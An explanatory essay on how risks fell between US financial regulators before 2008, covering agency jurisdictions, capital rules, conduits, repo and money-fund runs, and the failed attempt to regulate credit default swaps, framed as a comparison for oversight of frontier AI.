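# Risks that fell between US financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, and what they suggest for frontier AI

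## Who supervised what in American finance before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis began when American borrowers with weak credit histories defaulted in large numbers on home loans known as subprime mortgages. Banks and investors around the world held securities built from those mortgages, and by autumn 2008 the US government was committing hundreds of billions of dollars to keep large financial firms from failing. *Financial Regulation* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state agencies that shared the work of financial supervision. But none of them had the job of watching the system as a whole, and some large risks had no responsible supervisor. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, raises the question of whether similar gaps exist, because the firm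 that trains a model, the firm that supplies its computing and the firm that puts it to use answer to different bodies. How far the comparison holds depends on exactly what went wrong in finance, so this section sets out who supervised whom.

### Firms, charters and agencies

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, and lends much of the money out for years at a time. If too many depositors want their money at once, the bank has to sell assets cheaply to pay them, and the losses can make it fail. The federal government therefore insures deposits, and banks accept supervision in return. A thrift also takes insured deposits but lends mainly for housing. A broker-dealer buys and sells securities, such as shares and bonds, for customers (as broker) and for itself (as dealer). The big Wall Street investment banks were groups of companies built around a broker-dealer.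 An insurer collects premiums and promises to pay claims. A holding company owns a bank or thrift and often other businesses too.

Each kind of firm had its own agencies, and the agencies cared about different things.

| Agency | Founded | Whom it supervised | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 1863 | Nearly 1,700 national banks | Soundness of each bank |
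| Federal Reserve (the Fed, the central bank) | 1913 | Nearly 900 state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System; holding companies that owned banks | Soundness of banks, alongside monetary policy |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 1933 | Over 5,200 state-chartered institutions outside the Federal Reserve System; backup powers over every institution it insured | Soundness of banks and safety of the insurance fund |
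| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1934 | Broker-dealers, stock exchanges, mutual funds; disclosures by companies that sold securities to the public | Honest disclosure and fair markets |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 1974 | Futures exchanges and brokers | Fraud and manipulation |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | 1989 | About 820 thrifts, and the holding companies that owned them | Soundness of thrifts |
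| State banking departments | Various | State-chartered banks, jointly with the Fed or FDIC; many lenders that were not banks | Soundness of banks; consumer protection |
| State insurance departments | Various | Insurers, across as many as 55 jurisdictions | Ability to pay claims |

The counts come from GAO and date from around 2007. A separate federal agency supervised credit unions, and another supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought mortgages from lenders.

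Congress built this system piecemeal, creating most of the agencies after a crisis and seldom taking authority away from existing ones. The political compromise that created the FDIC in 1933 apparently ruled out removing supervisory authority from any existing federal or state agency, according to the FDIC's own history as quoted in *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin 2019). The FDIC therefore became a third federal bank supervisor, responsible for the insured state banks that the other two did not supervise.

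A bank's supervisor depended on its charter, the licence under which it operated. The agency that grants a charter can attach conditions to it, examine the holder and, as a last resort, revoke it, so licensing and supervision go together. A bank with a national charter answered to the OCC. A bank with a state charter answered to its state banking department and also to a federal agency, which was the Fed if the bank had joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC if it had not. A thrift answered to the OTS. Banks could change charters, and the OCC and OTS were funded by fees from the firms they supervised, so both agencies had a reason to compete for firms to supervise.

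Supervision depended on the type of firm, so two firms could do the same business and be supervised quite differently. A family might get the same mortgage from a national bank, a state bank, a thrift or an independent mortgage company. No federal agency routinely examined independent mortgage companies, though the Federal Trade Commission could enforce consumer protection law against them.

The agencies differed in their powers as well as their jurisdictions. According to *Who Regulates Whom?*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Jickling and Murphy 2009), bank supervisors could order a bank to cut back a type of lending or sell particular assets, and could seize it if it did not recover. The SEC had no comparable powers. Securities law required firms to disclose their risks to investors but left them free to take those risks.

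### Capital and securitisation

The chief tool for keeping a bank sound is a capital requirement. Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts. It belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. The Basel accords, a set of international agreements, set the basic requirement at 8 percent of a bank's assets after weighting each asset for risk. A bank with $100 million of business loans at full weight needed $8 million of capital against them, and could lose that much before its debts exceeded its assets. Home mortgages carried a weight of 35 percent in the version of the accords that Jickling and Murphy tabulate, so $100 million of mortgages needed only 35 percent of $8 million, or $2.8 million. Bonds of the safest governments carried a weight of zero, so they needed no capital. American supervisors added a cruder minimum of 3 or 4 percent of total assets, regardless of the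 weights.

Capital requirements limit how much a bank can lend or invest, so banks arrange their portfolios to need less capital, and supervisors keep revising the rules in response. Broker-dealers had a separate rule, which capped their debts at 15 times their liquid capital. This looks much like the banks' rule, since it required liquid capital of at least 6⅔ percent of debts, but its purpose was to make a failing firm stop trading while it could still pay its customers. The SEC had no power to stop the firm earlier from taking the risks that were using up its capital.

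Securitisation complicated this arrangement. A lender, or an investment bank that has bought loans from lenders, pools many mortgages and sells investors securities that are paid from the borrowers' instalments. The lender gets its money back immediately and can lend again, and if it has truly passed on the risk, it no longer needs capital against those loans. The securities' holders then bear the losses if borrowers default. GAO concluded that this gave everyone along the chain a reason to care more about the volume of loans than about their quality. Securitisation also moved risk between the types of firm in the table, since a loan from a state-licensed lender could end up, as part of a security, on the books of a national bank or an insurer.

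### One group, several supervisors

For much of the twentieth century, the divisions among agencies roughly matched the divisions among firms. The Glass-Steagall provisions of the 1933 banking law separated commercial banking from investment banking, so an agency that supervised one kind of business usually saw most of the firm. From 1987 the Fed loosened this separation by letting subsidiaries of bank holding companies earn up to 5 percent of their revenue from underwriting securities, and it raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let a single holding company own banks, broker-dealers and insurers together. Among the American firms in the world's 500 largest financial firms, the share with substantial business in more than one sector rose from 42 percent in 1995 to 62 percent in 2000, according to research at the International Monetary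 Fund cited by GAO. Much of that rise presumably came before the Act.

Congress let the businesses combine and left their supervisors in place. Suppose a parent company owned a national bank, a broker-dealer and a life insurer. The OCC supervised the bank. The SEC supervised the broker-dealer and a state department supervised the insurer, each as functional regulator, the agency that supervises one kind of business wherever in a group it sits. Above them the Fed acted as consolidated supervisor, responsible for a view of the whole group. (Fed officials usually said "umbrella supervisor".)

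*Umbrella Supervision* (Haubrich and Thomson, 2005) shows why a group needs a consolidated supervisor through the case of the Butcher brothers, who owned or controlled about 40 banks and thrifts with no holding company over them. Seven agencies shared the examinations, and the brothers hid bad loans by moving them between banks. Nobody caught this until the FDIC examined all the major Butcher banks at the same time. Eight of them were closed in 1983, which cost the FDIC nearly $383 million. By 2005 the problem was more general, because large groups were managing their risks from head office, by line of business, while functional regulators still looked at one legal entity at a time.

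Even so, Congress limited the Fed's powers as consolidated supervisor. The Act, *106th Congress Public Law 102*, required the Fed to rely as far as possible on reports by the functional regulators. The Fed could examine a broker-dealer or insurer in the group only if it had reasonable cause to think that the firm posed a material risk to an affiliated bank or was breaking a law the Fed enforced, or if it could not otherwise understand the group's systems for controlling risks to the bank. It could not set capital rules for a broker-dealer or insurer that already met its own regulator's. It could act directly against such a firm's unsafe practices only if they threatened an affiliated bank or the payment system and acting on the bank itself would not be enough. A state insurance department could also block the Fed from making an insurer put money into a struggling affiliated bank, though the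 Fed could then order the group to divest the bank.

Meyer, then a Fed governor, made a case for these limits in *The Implications of Financial Modernization Legislation for Bank Supervision* (1999). He explained that deposit insurance and access to central bank loans weaken creditors' incentive to watch what a bank does, and that supervision makes up for this. Extending bank-style supervision to insurers and broker-dealers might lead their creditors to think the government stood behind those firms as well, and to stop watching them. The Federal Reserve Board (2001) defended the holding company form on similar grounds, saying it put as much distance as possible between the bank and the new activities.

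This is a sensible way to protect an insurance fund, but nearly every power on the list depends on harm to an insured bank. If a broker-dealer endangered its trading partners but not its sister bank, the Fed had little basis to act apart from the clause about the payment system. In *Have We Only Just Begun*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis was already worried that the Act's objectives for supervising holding companies might be too vague.

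The Fed was also the consolidated supervisor only of groups that contained a bank. The OTS filled that role for holding companies that owned a thrift but no bank. Some of these groups were not mainly in the savings business, and Jickling and Murphy list the investment banks Lehman Brothers and Morgan Stanley among them. No statute made any agency the supervisor of investment bank groups as such, so a group that owned neither a bank nor a thrift had no consolidated supervisor by law.

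### A sound firm and a stable system

Most of these agencies checked whether a particular firm could meet its obligations or whether trading in a particular market was honest. Whether the financial system would keep lending and making payments if several firms got into trouble together is a separate question. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the system spreads and damages the whole system and the economy. Jickling and Murphy point out that economists sometimes use the term for any risk that a firm cannot diversify away, but the first meaning is the one that matters for supervision.

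A system of individually sound firms can still be unstable. In good years few loans default, so any one bank can reasonably borrow more and hold less capital, and an examiner who looks only at that bank may find nothing wrong. If all banks do the same, the extra lending raises the price of whatever people borrow to buy. When the price falls, every bank's balance sheet weakens at once, and banks that sell assets to protect themselves push prices down further for the rest. Although each firm has good reason to avoid its own ruin, it has little reason to give up profit to protect the others.

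The Fed came closest to having responsibility for risks that fell between regulators, partly by default, Jickling and Murphy think. As lender of last resort, it could offer emergency loans, which had been enough to calm markets after the 1987 stock market crash and during the Asian crises of 1997 and 1998, but not in 2007. The power to lend once trouble has started is also a poor substitute for the power to prevent risks from building up. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets was a coordinating body, but its members were the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, which left out the OCC, the FDIC, the OTS and the state insurance departments.

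Officials knew about the gap before the worst of the crisis. The Treasury Department's *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure* (2008), published that March, identified it as the most significant weakness of functional regulation: no single regulator had all the information and authority needed to monitor systemic risk. SEC chairman Christopher Cox agreed in a statement on the plan (SEC, 2008) that such risk "cannot be neatly parceled along outdated regulatory lines". GAO thought it unclear whether a supervisor responsible for systemic risk would have prevented the crisis, and said only that one would have had a better chance of seeing the breadth of the problem early. Congress responded in 2010 with a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Who Regulates Whom?*, the reform did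 not reduce the number of agencies on net.

### Four ways a risk goes unowned

An unowned risk is one that no agency has both the duty and the power to control. Before 2008, a risk could end up unowned, or nearly so, in four ways.

1. No agency has authority over it. Credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a named debt goes unpaid, changed hands in a private market that Congress had left largely outside regulation in 2000.
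2. The agency with authority has a duty to protect something else. AIG, a global insurance group, had the OTS as its consolidated supervisor because it owned a thrift, and the purpose of the OTS was to keep thrifts safe.
3. Supervision depends on the firm's choice or consent. From 2004 the SEC oversaw the largest investment banks as whole groups under a voluntary programme, and its only sanction was to remove a firm from it.
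4. The agency has authority and does not use it. The OTS, as Mullin recounts, let the mortgage lender Countrywide rewrite the terms of problem loans, which delayed foreclosures and made the firm look healthier than it was.

A case can belong to more than one of these categories. Countrywide's involved both lax supervision and the firm's choice of regulator, since it gave up a national bank charter in 2007 to be supervised by the OTS. Unused authority fits the definition badly, because an agency with both the duty and the power to act is formally responsible for the risk. It is on the list because the result can look the same from outside, but it needs a different remedy. A new statute can close a gap in authority, but it does little about a supervisor that already has the power to act and chooses not to. Those who blame the divided structure and those who blame the people running it therefore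 disagree mainly about how much of the 2008 crisis came from unused powers.

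## How bank-like lending moved outside bank supervision

By 2007 a great deal of American lending took place outside insured and supervised banks. Like bank lending, it was funded by short-term borrowing, but it had no insured deposits behind it. This is called shadow banking. Much of it still depended on promises from supervised banks, and those banks' supervisors had decided how much capital the promises required.

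*Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) puts shadow bank liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, against about $14 trillion at traditional banks. The $22 trillion is a gross figure, so if a money market fund holds the debt of a vehicle that holds a mortgage security, the same mortgage is counted three times. The total also includes the liabilities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much shadow banks lent to households and firms, but it shows how much of the financial system had come to operate through shadow banks.

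### One mortgage, four links

Suppose that in 2006 a family with a weak credit history borrows $200,000 from an independent mortgage company. The interest rate is fixed for two or three years and then jumps, which in effect forces the family to refinance. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) describes this as the usual design of a subprime loan, and it worked while house prices were rising. The mortgage company takes no deposits. It borrowed the $200,000 short-term and must sell the loan to repay its lenders. A state banking department supervises the company, checking that it holds a licence and obeys the state's lending laws.

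An investment bank buys the loan along with thousands of others and transfers them to a securitisation vehicle, a legal shell that exists only to hold them. The vehicle sells securities ranked by order of payment. The lowest-ranking securities absorb the first losses, so the highest-ranking can get the top credit rating, AAA, even though the underlying loans are risky. The vehicle has no supervisor and no capital requirement. The SEC (2005) rule for asset-backed securities covered registration, disclosure and reporting, so that investors could find out what was in the pool of loans.

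Many holders of the AAA securities financed them with money borrowed for a few days or weeks. One kind of holder was a conduit, a vehicle that a bank sets up to buy long-term assets and fund them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured by those assets. A structured investment vehicle (SIV) is similar but also sells some longer-term debt without a bank guarantee. The conduit itself had no supervisor, but the bank's supervisors decided how much capital the bank needed for any promise to support the conduit.

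The other kind of holder was a broker-dealer that borrowed through repo, selling the securities for cash and agreeing to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The SEC regulated the broker-dealer under its liquid-capital rule.

A money market fund is at the end of the chain, and it buys the conduit's paper or lends to the broker-dealer through repo. The fund collects cash from households and companies and aims to keep each of its shares worth exactly $1, so its investors treat it much like a bank account, although it has no deposit insurance. The SEC also supervises the fund, and limits the maturity, credit risk and illiquidity of its holdings.

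Real chains were often longer. Pozsar and colleagues divide the process into seven steps, each with its own type of firm and source of funds, and observe that lower-quality loans generally needed more steps. Car loans might reach a money market fund in three steps, while a pool of subprime mortgages usually took seven or more because it needed more repackaging before a fund could buy the result. A loan that might run for 30 years was then funded with cash that investors could withdraw the same day.

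### Why the funding could run

Conduits typically held assets with three to five years to run and funded them with paper that came due within 30 days. Suppose a conduit holds $1 billion of loans that repay evenly over four years, funded by $1 billion of 30-day paper, with an equal amount coming due each day. It owes investors about $33 million a day, but the loans bring in only about $0.7 million. It normally sells new paper to repay the old, so if investors stop buying, it runs short of money on the first day.

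An investor who suspects that other investors will leave has reason not to renew, even if they think the loans are sound. If the others left, the conduit would have to sell loans quickly at poor prices, and the remaining investors would take the loss. Leaving early costs a little interest at most, so a cautious investor leaves. An insured depositor has no reason to hurry, because the government would repay the deposit even if the bank failed.

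A private guarantee can substitute for deposit insurance as long as investors trust the guarantor. Pozsar and colleagues think the private guarantees failed mainly because rating agencies, risk managers, investors and regulators underestimated how closely the prices of highly rated securities would move together in a crisis. The guarantors had therefore charged too little for their guarantees and held too little capital and cash to back them.

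The run on asset-backed commercial paper began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. This paper was then the largest money market instrument in the United States, bigger than Treasury bills. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate on overnight loans between banks. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. These figures come from *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), which examines why banks built conduits and who paid when the paper stopped selling.

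### The capital rule of 2004

Banks guaranteed most conduit paper in one of two ways. A credit guarantee required the bank to pay investors even if the assets had defaulted. A liquidity guarantee required it to pay only if the assets were not in default, and was meant to cover sound assets that could not be sold in time. American supervisors required banks to hold as much capital against a credit guarantee as if they owned the assets. Before 2004, they required none against a liquidity guarantee of a year or less.

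In practice the two were almost the same. The contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving indicator, such as a rating downgrade or the share of borrowers behind on their payments. According to Acharya and colleagues, half of the outstanding paper had 28 days or less to run. Investors who saw trouble coming could therefore collect their money from the bank before the assets counted as in default.

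The treatment came up for review because of Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001 after hiding debt in vehicles similar to conduits. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, required a company to put a vehicle on its own balance sheet if it bore most of the vehicle's risks or rewards. For many banks this would have brought conduit assets back onto the balance sheet and required full capital against them. Bank supervisors prevented the full capital requirement. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004) announced a joint rule by the OCC, the Fed, the FDIC and the OTS. It let banks permanently exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted totals and hold capital against the guarantee instead, at a conversion factor of 10 percent for guarantees of a year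 or less.

A conversion factor is the share of a guarantee that counts as a loan. Multiplying the converted amount by the usual risk weight and the 8 percent minimum gives the capital a bank must hold. The table shows this calculation for $1 billion of business loans with a 100 percent risk weight.

| Where the loans sit | Amount that counts | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's books | $1 billion | $80 million |
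| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $1 billion | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of more than a year | $500 million | $40 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee of a year or less, before the 2004 rule | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same, at the 20 percent factor first proposed | $200 million | $16 million |
| The same, under the 2004 rule | $100 million | $8 million |

So the bank needed $8 million of capital instead of $80 million for nearly the same risk. For AAA securities, which carried a risk weight of only 20 percent, the figures were $1.6 million and $16 million. Many banks also gave a conduit a small credit guarantee that covered the first losses across all its assets, which reduced the saving. In the $80 million example, if the credit guarantee covered 10 percent of the assets, the bank needed $8 million for that part and $7.2 million for the liquidity guarantee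 on the rest. The total of $15.2 million was still less than a fifth of the ordinary requirement.

The rule was both a tightening and a loophole. It raised the capital charge on short-term guarantees from zero, but it also cancelled the effect on risk-weighted capital of an accounting change that would have raised the charge much further.

The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS explained their reasons in the text of the rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004). They thought that sponsoring banks generally faced only limited risk from conduits. But they also wrote that a bank might have to buy assets out of a conduit at the first sign of deterioration, and that most purchases of rated assets were made above market price, which amounts to protecting investors against credit losses. The agencies had first proposed a factor of 20 percent.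 Seven of the 13 comment letters objected that this was too high, and six of those seven suggested between 5 and 10 percent. The agencies settled on 10 percent, partly because their examiners had found that it better matched the capital that banks themselves chose to hold against these guarantees. Matching the banks' own choices is a weak test, because a capital requirement is only useful where it exceeds what the bank would have held anyway.

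As a safeguard, the rule counted a guarantee in full if it could be used to buy assets 90 or more days overdue (the agencies had proposed 60) or rated securities that had fallen below investment grade. But most paper came due well within 90 days, so investors could still be repaid at the bank's expense before a newly overdue loan reached the 90-day limit.

The agencies also refused the industry's request to exempt conduits from the cruder minimum capital requirement of 3 or 4 percent of total assets. For a $1 billion conduit that is $30 million or $40 million, so it might have mattered more than the $8 million. Banks avoided it by selling outsiders a note that took on the conduit's expected loss. Under the accounting standard, they could then take the conduit off the balance sheet again. The expected loss was tiny because past default rates were very low. One industry estimate that Acharya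 and colleagues cite put such notes at 0.1 percent of conduit assets, or $1 million for a $1 billion conduit. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and kept less than $1 billion of its approximately $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet.

### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues used reports from the rating agency Moody's to collect data on essentially all conduits from 2001 to 2009, then matched the conduits to the banks that sponsored them. On 1 January 2007, 301 conduits had $1.2 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, and liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of it. Citigroup sponsored $92.7 billion, slightly more than its core capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored more than twice its core capital.

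If banks used conduits to get around capital rules, those short of capital should have used them more. Among 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006, those with less equity relative to total assets did sponsor more paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 40 percent less of this paper than the average bank. The ratio that supervisors used, capital to risk-weighted assets, was only weakly related to conduit activity, as one would expect if conduits were keeping that ratio up.

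This is a correlation, and thinly capitalised banks might have wanted conduits for some other reason. The study's most convincing evidence is therefore its comparison with credit guarantees, which exposed the bank to almost the same risk but saved no capital. The study found no such correlation for those guarantees. The timing is also consistent with banks using conduits to save capital, since conduit paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing rapidly again in late 2004. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because the mortgage boom was under way in the same years.

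Between July 2007 and December 2008, only 2.5 percent of the commercial paper defaulted, and none of the paper that defaulted had a liquidity or credit guarantee. SIVs had the highest default rate, at 16.6 percent of their paper, and conduits that could postpone repayment defaulted on 7.4 percent. Sponsors therefore bore nearly all the losses on the assets. Nobody has published the actual loss rates, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5 and 15 percent. They estimated that sponsors lost $68 billion at the lower rate and $204 billion at the higher one, while outside investors lost no more than about $5 billion. The dollar amounts are rough, but the split between sponsors and investors does not depend much on the assumed rate.

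Investors seem to have understood part of this quickly. In the three days around 9 August 2007, the share price of a bank with conduit paper equal to its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with none.

### The run on repo

A repo lender has no deposit insurance and relies on collateral instead. Since the 1980s, American bankruptcy law has let the lender sell the collateral at once if the borrower defaults, while most other creditors have to wait for the court. To protect itself against a fall in price, the lender advances less than the securities are worth, a difference called the haircut. In Gorton and Metrick's (2010) example, a lender who pays $80 for securities worth $100 has applied a haircut of 20 percent.

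With a haircut of 2 percent, a borrower can borrow $98 against $100 of securities and puts in $2 of its own. If the lender raises the haircut to 20 percent the next morning, the borrower can borrow only $80 against the same securities. It must replace the other $18 with its own money, although nobody has defaulted and the price of the securities has not moved. If it has only its original $2, it can hold just $10 of securities and must sell the other $90. Other borrowers in the same position are selling too, so prices fall, and lenders have a reason to raise haircuts again.

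Gorton and Metrick argue in a 2012 paper that the panic of 2007 and 2008 was essentially a run on repo. Their index of haircuts on collateral other than Treasury securities rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral altogether. By their calculation, an average haircut of 20 percent in a $10 trillion repo market would leave borrowers $2 trillion short.

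They also examined prices for 392 securitised bonds and related assets. Bonds with no connection to subprime housing lost value as a measure of distrust between banks rose, but their prices did not track an index of subprime mortgages. This would explain how trouble in one part of the mortgage market spread to car loans and credit cards, though they describe the evidence as correlation.

*Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) estimates how much money left the repo market. It uses data on about 16,000 repos from the regulatory filings of the 20 largest money market fund families, along with survey data on securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds from large portfolios, take cash as collateral and invest it, as AIG's insurance companies did. Money market funds and securities lenders together supplied more than half of the repo money that came into shadow banking from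 outside.

Just before the crisis, these lenders were financing $196 billion of private asset-backed securities through repo, about 4 percent of those outstanding. Asset-backed commercial paper financed 23 percent. By early 2009, short-term funding for the securities had fallen by $1.4 trillion.

| Source of funding | Second quarter of 2007 | First quarter of 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed commercial paper | $1,173 billion | $511 billion | $662 billion |
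| Securities that money funds and securities lenders held directly | $745 billion | $175 billion | $570 billion |
| Repo from money funds and securities lenders | $196 billion | $14 billion | $182 billion |

Repo against these securities almost vanished, so there was a run, but the run accounted for only 13 percent of the loss. Commercial paper began to shrink in the summer of 2007, while repo of this kind kept growing until the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

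Part of the disagreement is about double counting. If a money market fund lends a dollar to one dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund, the dealers' statistics show $2 of repo, although only $1 has entered the system. Estimates of a $10 trillion market include a lot of this double counting. The haircuts also differ. In the money funds' own repos, the haircut on corporate debt and private asset-backed securities rose from around 3 or 4 percent to between 5 and 7 percent, far below 50 percent. Gorton and Metrick's haircuts came from trades between dealers, and their index gives nine asset classes equal weight regardless of how much of each was traded.

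Krishnamurthy and colleagues have the better evidence on which funding disappeared, but their data cannot rule out a damaging squeeze among dealers and hedge funds, because nobody had figures for the volume of repo between them. They also found that the loss fell heavily on a few firms, which is how a market that supplies a small part of total funding can still bring down a large firm. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup had each used private securities as collateral for close to half of their repo borrowing from money funds, and Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also depended on repo.

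### The Reserve Primary Fund

The run reached money market funds, the last link in the lending chain, in September 2008. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with more than $60 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, little more than 1 percent of its assets. A bank could have absorbed such a loss out of capital, but a money market fund has no capital, so the loss directly reduced the value of its shares. Investors rushed to withdraw, and the next day the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents.

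Investors in other funds could not easily tell which would be next. Between September and December, investors withdrew $234 billion from taxable funds that lent to private borrowers and put $489 billion into funds that held only government securities, according to industry figures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite. The Treasury stopped the run within days by offering a temporary guarantee of money fund shares, backed by $50 billion. In effect, the government provided deposit insurance after the run had begun, to funds that had not paid for it and that no bank supervisor had examined.

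### The gap at each link

State banking departments had authority over mortgage companies and a duty to protect borrowers. But if a family could not pay after its interest rate jumped, the loss might fall on a fund or bank several steps away, which no state department had a duty to protect. Similarly, the SEC could require disclosure from securitisation vehicles, but no agency had authority over how much risk they put into their securities.

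Three of the gaps affected repo. The SEC's capital rule for broker-dealers protected their customers, and the agency could oversee whole investment bank groups only if the groups consented. No agency was responsible for the repo market itself, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues knew of no regulator that had data on how much dealers lent to each other.

The SEC had authority over money market funds and a clear duty to protect their investors. Its rules kept the funds in short-term, highly rated and liquid assets. This was sensible protection for people with savings in the funds, but it also meant that the funds could and would stop lending at the first sign of trouble. It was nobody's job at the SEC to consider the risk to the borrowers.

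The evidence about lost funding suggests that the conduit was the most important link, and it differs from the others because its risk did not fall between regulators. The conduit itself had no supervisor, but the risk lay in the bank's guarantee. The OCC, the Fed, the FDIC and the OTS had full authority over that guarantee and a duty to keep the bank sound, and together they set its capital charge at a tenth of the normal level. The nearest of the four categories is authority that an agency has and does not use, although here the agencies did act. Spain and Portugal instead required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on a bank's books, and Acharya and colleagues found that no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit.

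## Why no agency could regulate credit default swaps

The banks that guaranteed conduits had four supervisors with full authority over the guarantees. A credit default swap (CDS) is also a guarantee against default, but in 2000 Congress barred the two obvious federal regulators from supervising the CDS market. State insurance departments kept some authority over the market but did not use it.

### A guarantee that was not insurance

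In a credit default swap, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to compensate the buyer if a named borrower fails to pay a named debt. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of a company's bonds and pays a bank 1 percent a year, or $100,000, for five years of protection. If the company never defaults, the bank earns $500,000. If the company defaults and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the fund can give the bank the bonds in exchange for the full $10 million, or keep them and collect the $6 million difference from the bank.

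The swap resembles insurance on the bonds but differs in two ways. A buyer of insurance must have something to lose and can claim only after losing it, whereas a hedge fund that owned none of the company's bonds could buy the same swap and collect the same $6 million. Wall Street calls this a naked swap. New York's insurance superintendent, Dinallo (2008), in *Hearing to Review the Role of Credit Derivatives in the U.S. Economy*, compared it to betting on a horse, where the bettor has no risk until he places the bet. An insurer must also hold reserves and capital against possible claims, but no such rule applied to sellers of swaps as such. A bank's supervisors could require capital for the swaps it sold, but other sellers might have nobody to require it.

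Swap sellers did face a pressure that insurers do not, because the parties revalue a swap as market prices change. If the going rate for protection on the company rises from 1 to 3 percent after a year, the pension fund's contract saves it $200,000 a year for four more years, so it is worth very roughly $800,000. If the contract provides for it, the fund can then make a collateral call, which is a demand for cash or securities as cover, even while the bonds are still paying in full. A seller with many such contracts can run out of cash before any of the bonds default.

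### The dispute of 1998

The legal status of swaps was in doubt long before credit default swaps mattered. The Commodity Exchange Act required futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now, to trade on a CFTC-approved exchange. A privately arranged future was illegal, and the losing party might persuade a court not to enforce it. Nobody had settled whether swaps were futures, though the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* concludes that, on a plain reading, the law covered off-exchange contracts.

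In 1993 the CFTC dealt with the problem by exempting most swaps between institutions or very rich individuals, as long as the parties negotiated the main terms and did not trade on anything like an exchange. It kept its power to pursue fraud and manipulation. But the exemption was the agency's own rule, which it could change. The exemption also would not have protected a CDS on a single company's bonds if a court had decided that the CDS was a future, because Congress had banned futures on individual companies' securities in the early 1980s and the CFTC had no power to exempt anything from that ban.

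In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which is a request for comment that comes before any proposed rule. Over-the-counter derivatives are privately traded contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The market had changed since 1993. Interest rate and currency contracts had grown to about two and a half times their size at the end of 1994, some swaps were becoming standardised, and GAO had identified 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records and report, and whether it should relax some of its existing limits. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and promised that any new restriction would apply only to future contracts.

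The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC objected the same day. In *Joint Statement*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. Their legal objection had some merit, because asking whether to regulate swaps under a futures statute implied that swaps might be futures. Dealers in credit swaps knew this could put their contracts in legal doubt. The officials also feared that the market "could flee to London", according to notes of a regulators' meeting that April quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

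The Treasury and its allies asked Congress to restrain the CFTC. *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) warned that one such bill would prevent the agency from acting in a market emergency. Such an emergency nearly occurred two months later, in September, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with very large derivatives positions, came close to failing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which put in about $3.6 billion. The fund's creditors were as sophisticated as any in the market, yet they had let it borrow enough to endanger them.

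In October, Congress nevertheless limited the CFTC's power to write rules on swaps until the end of March 1999 and froze the legal status of existing contracts. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group to study the market. At a Senate hearing in 2000, one of the chairmen, Richard Lugar, gave both the hedge fund's near-collapse and Born's concept release as reasons for the request.

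### What the Working Group recommended and Congress enacted

In November 1999, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* that Congress exclude private financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Act. Born had left by then, and her successor signed the report with the other members. The OTS, the OCC and the FDIC supported its conclusions.

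The group checked swaps against the usual reasons for regulating futures, which are to protect small customers, keep prices informative and prevent manipulation. Excluding swaps made sense by those tests. For example, nobody was likely to use interest rate swaps to manipulate interest rates. But none of the tests covered whether a seller could pay, which is one of the first things an insurance regulator asks. The group relied mainly on the parties to check each other's credit, since each had an interest in doing so.

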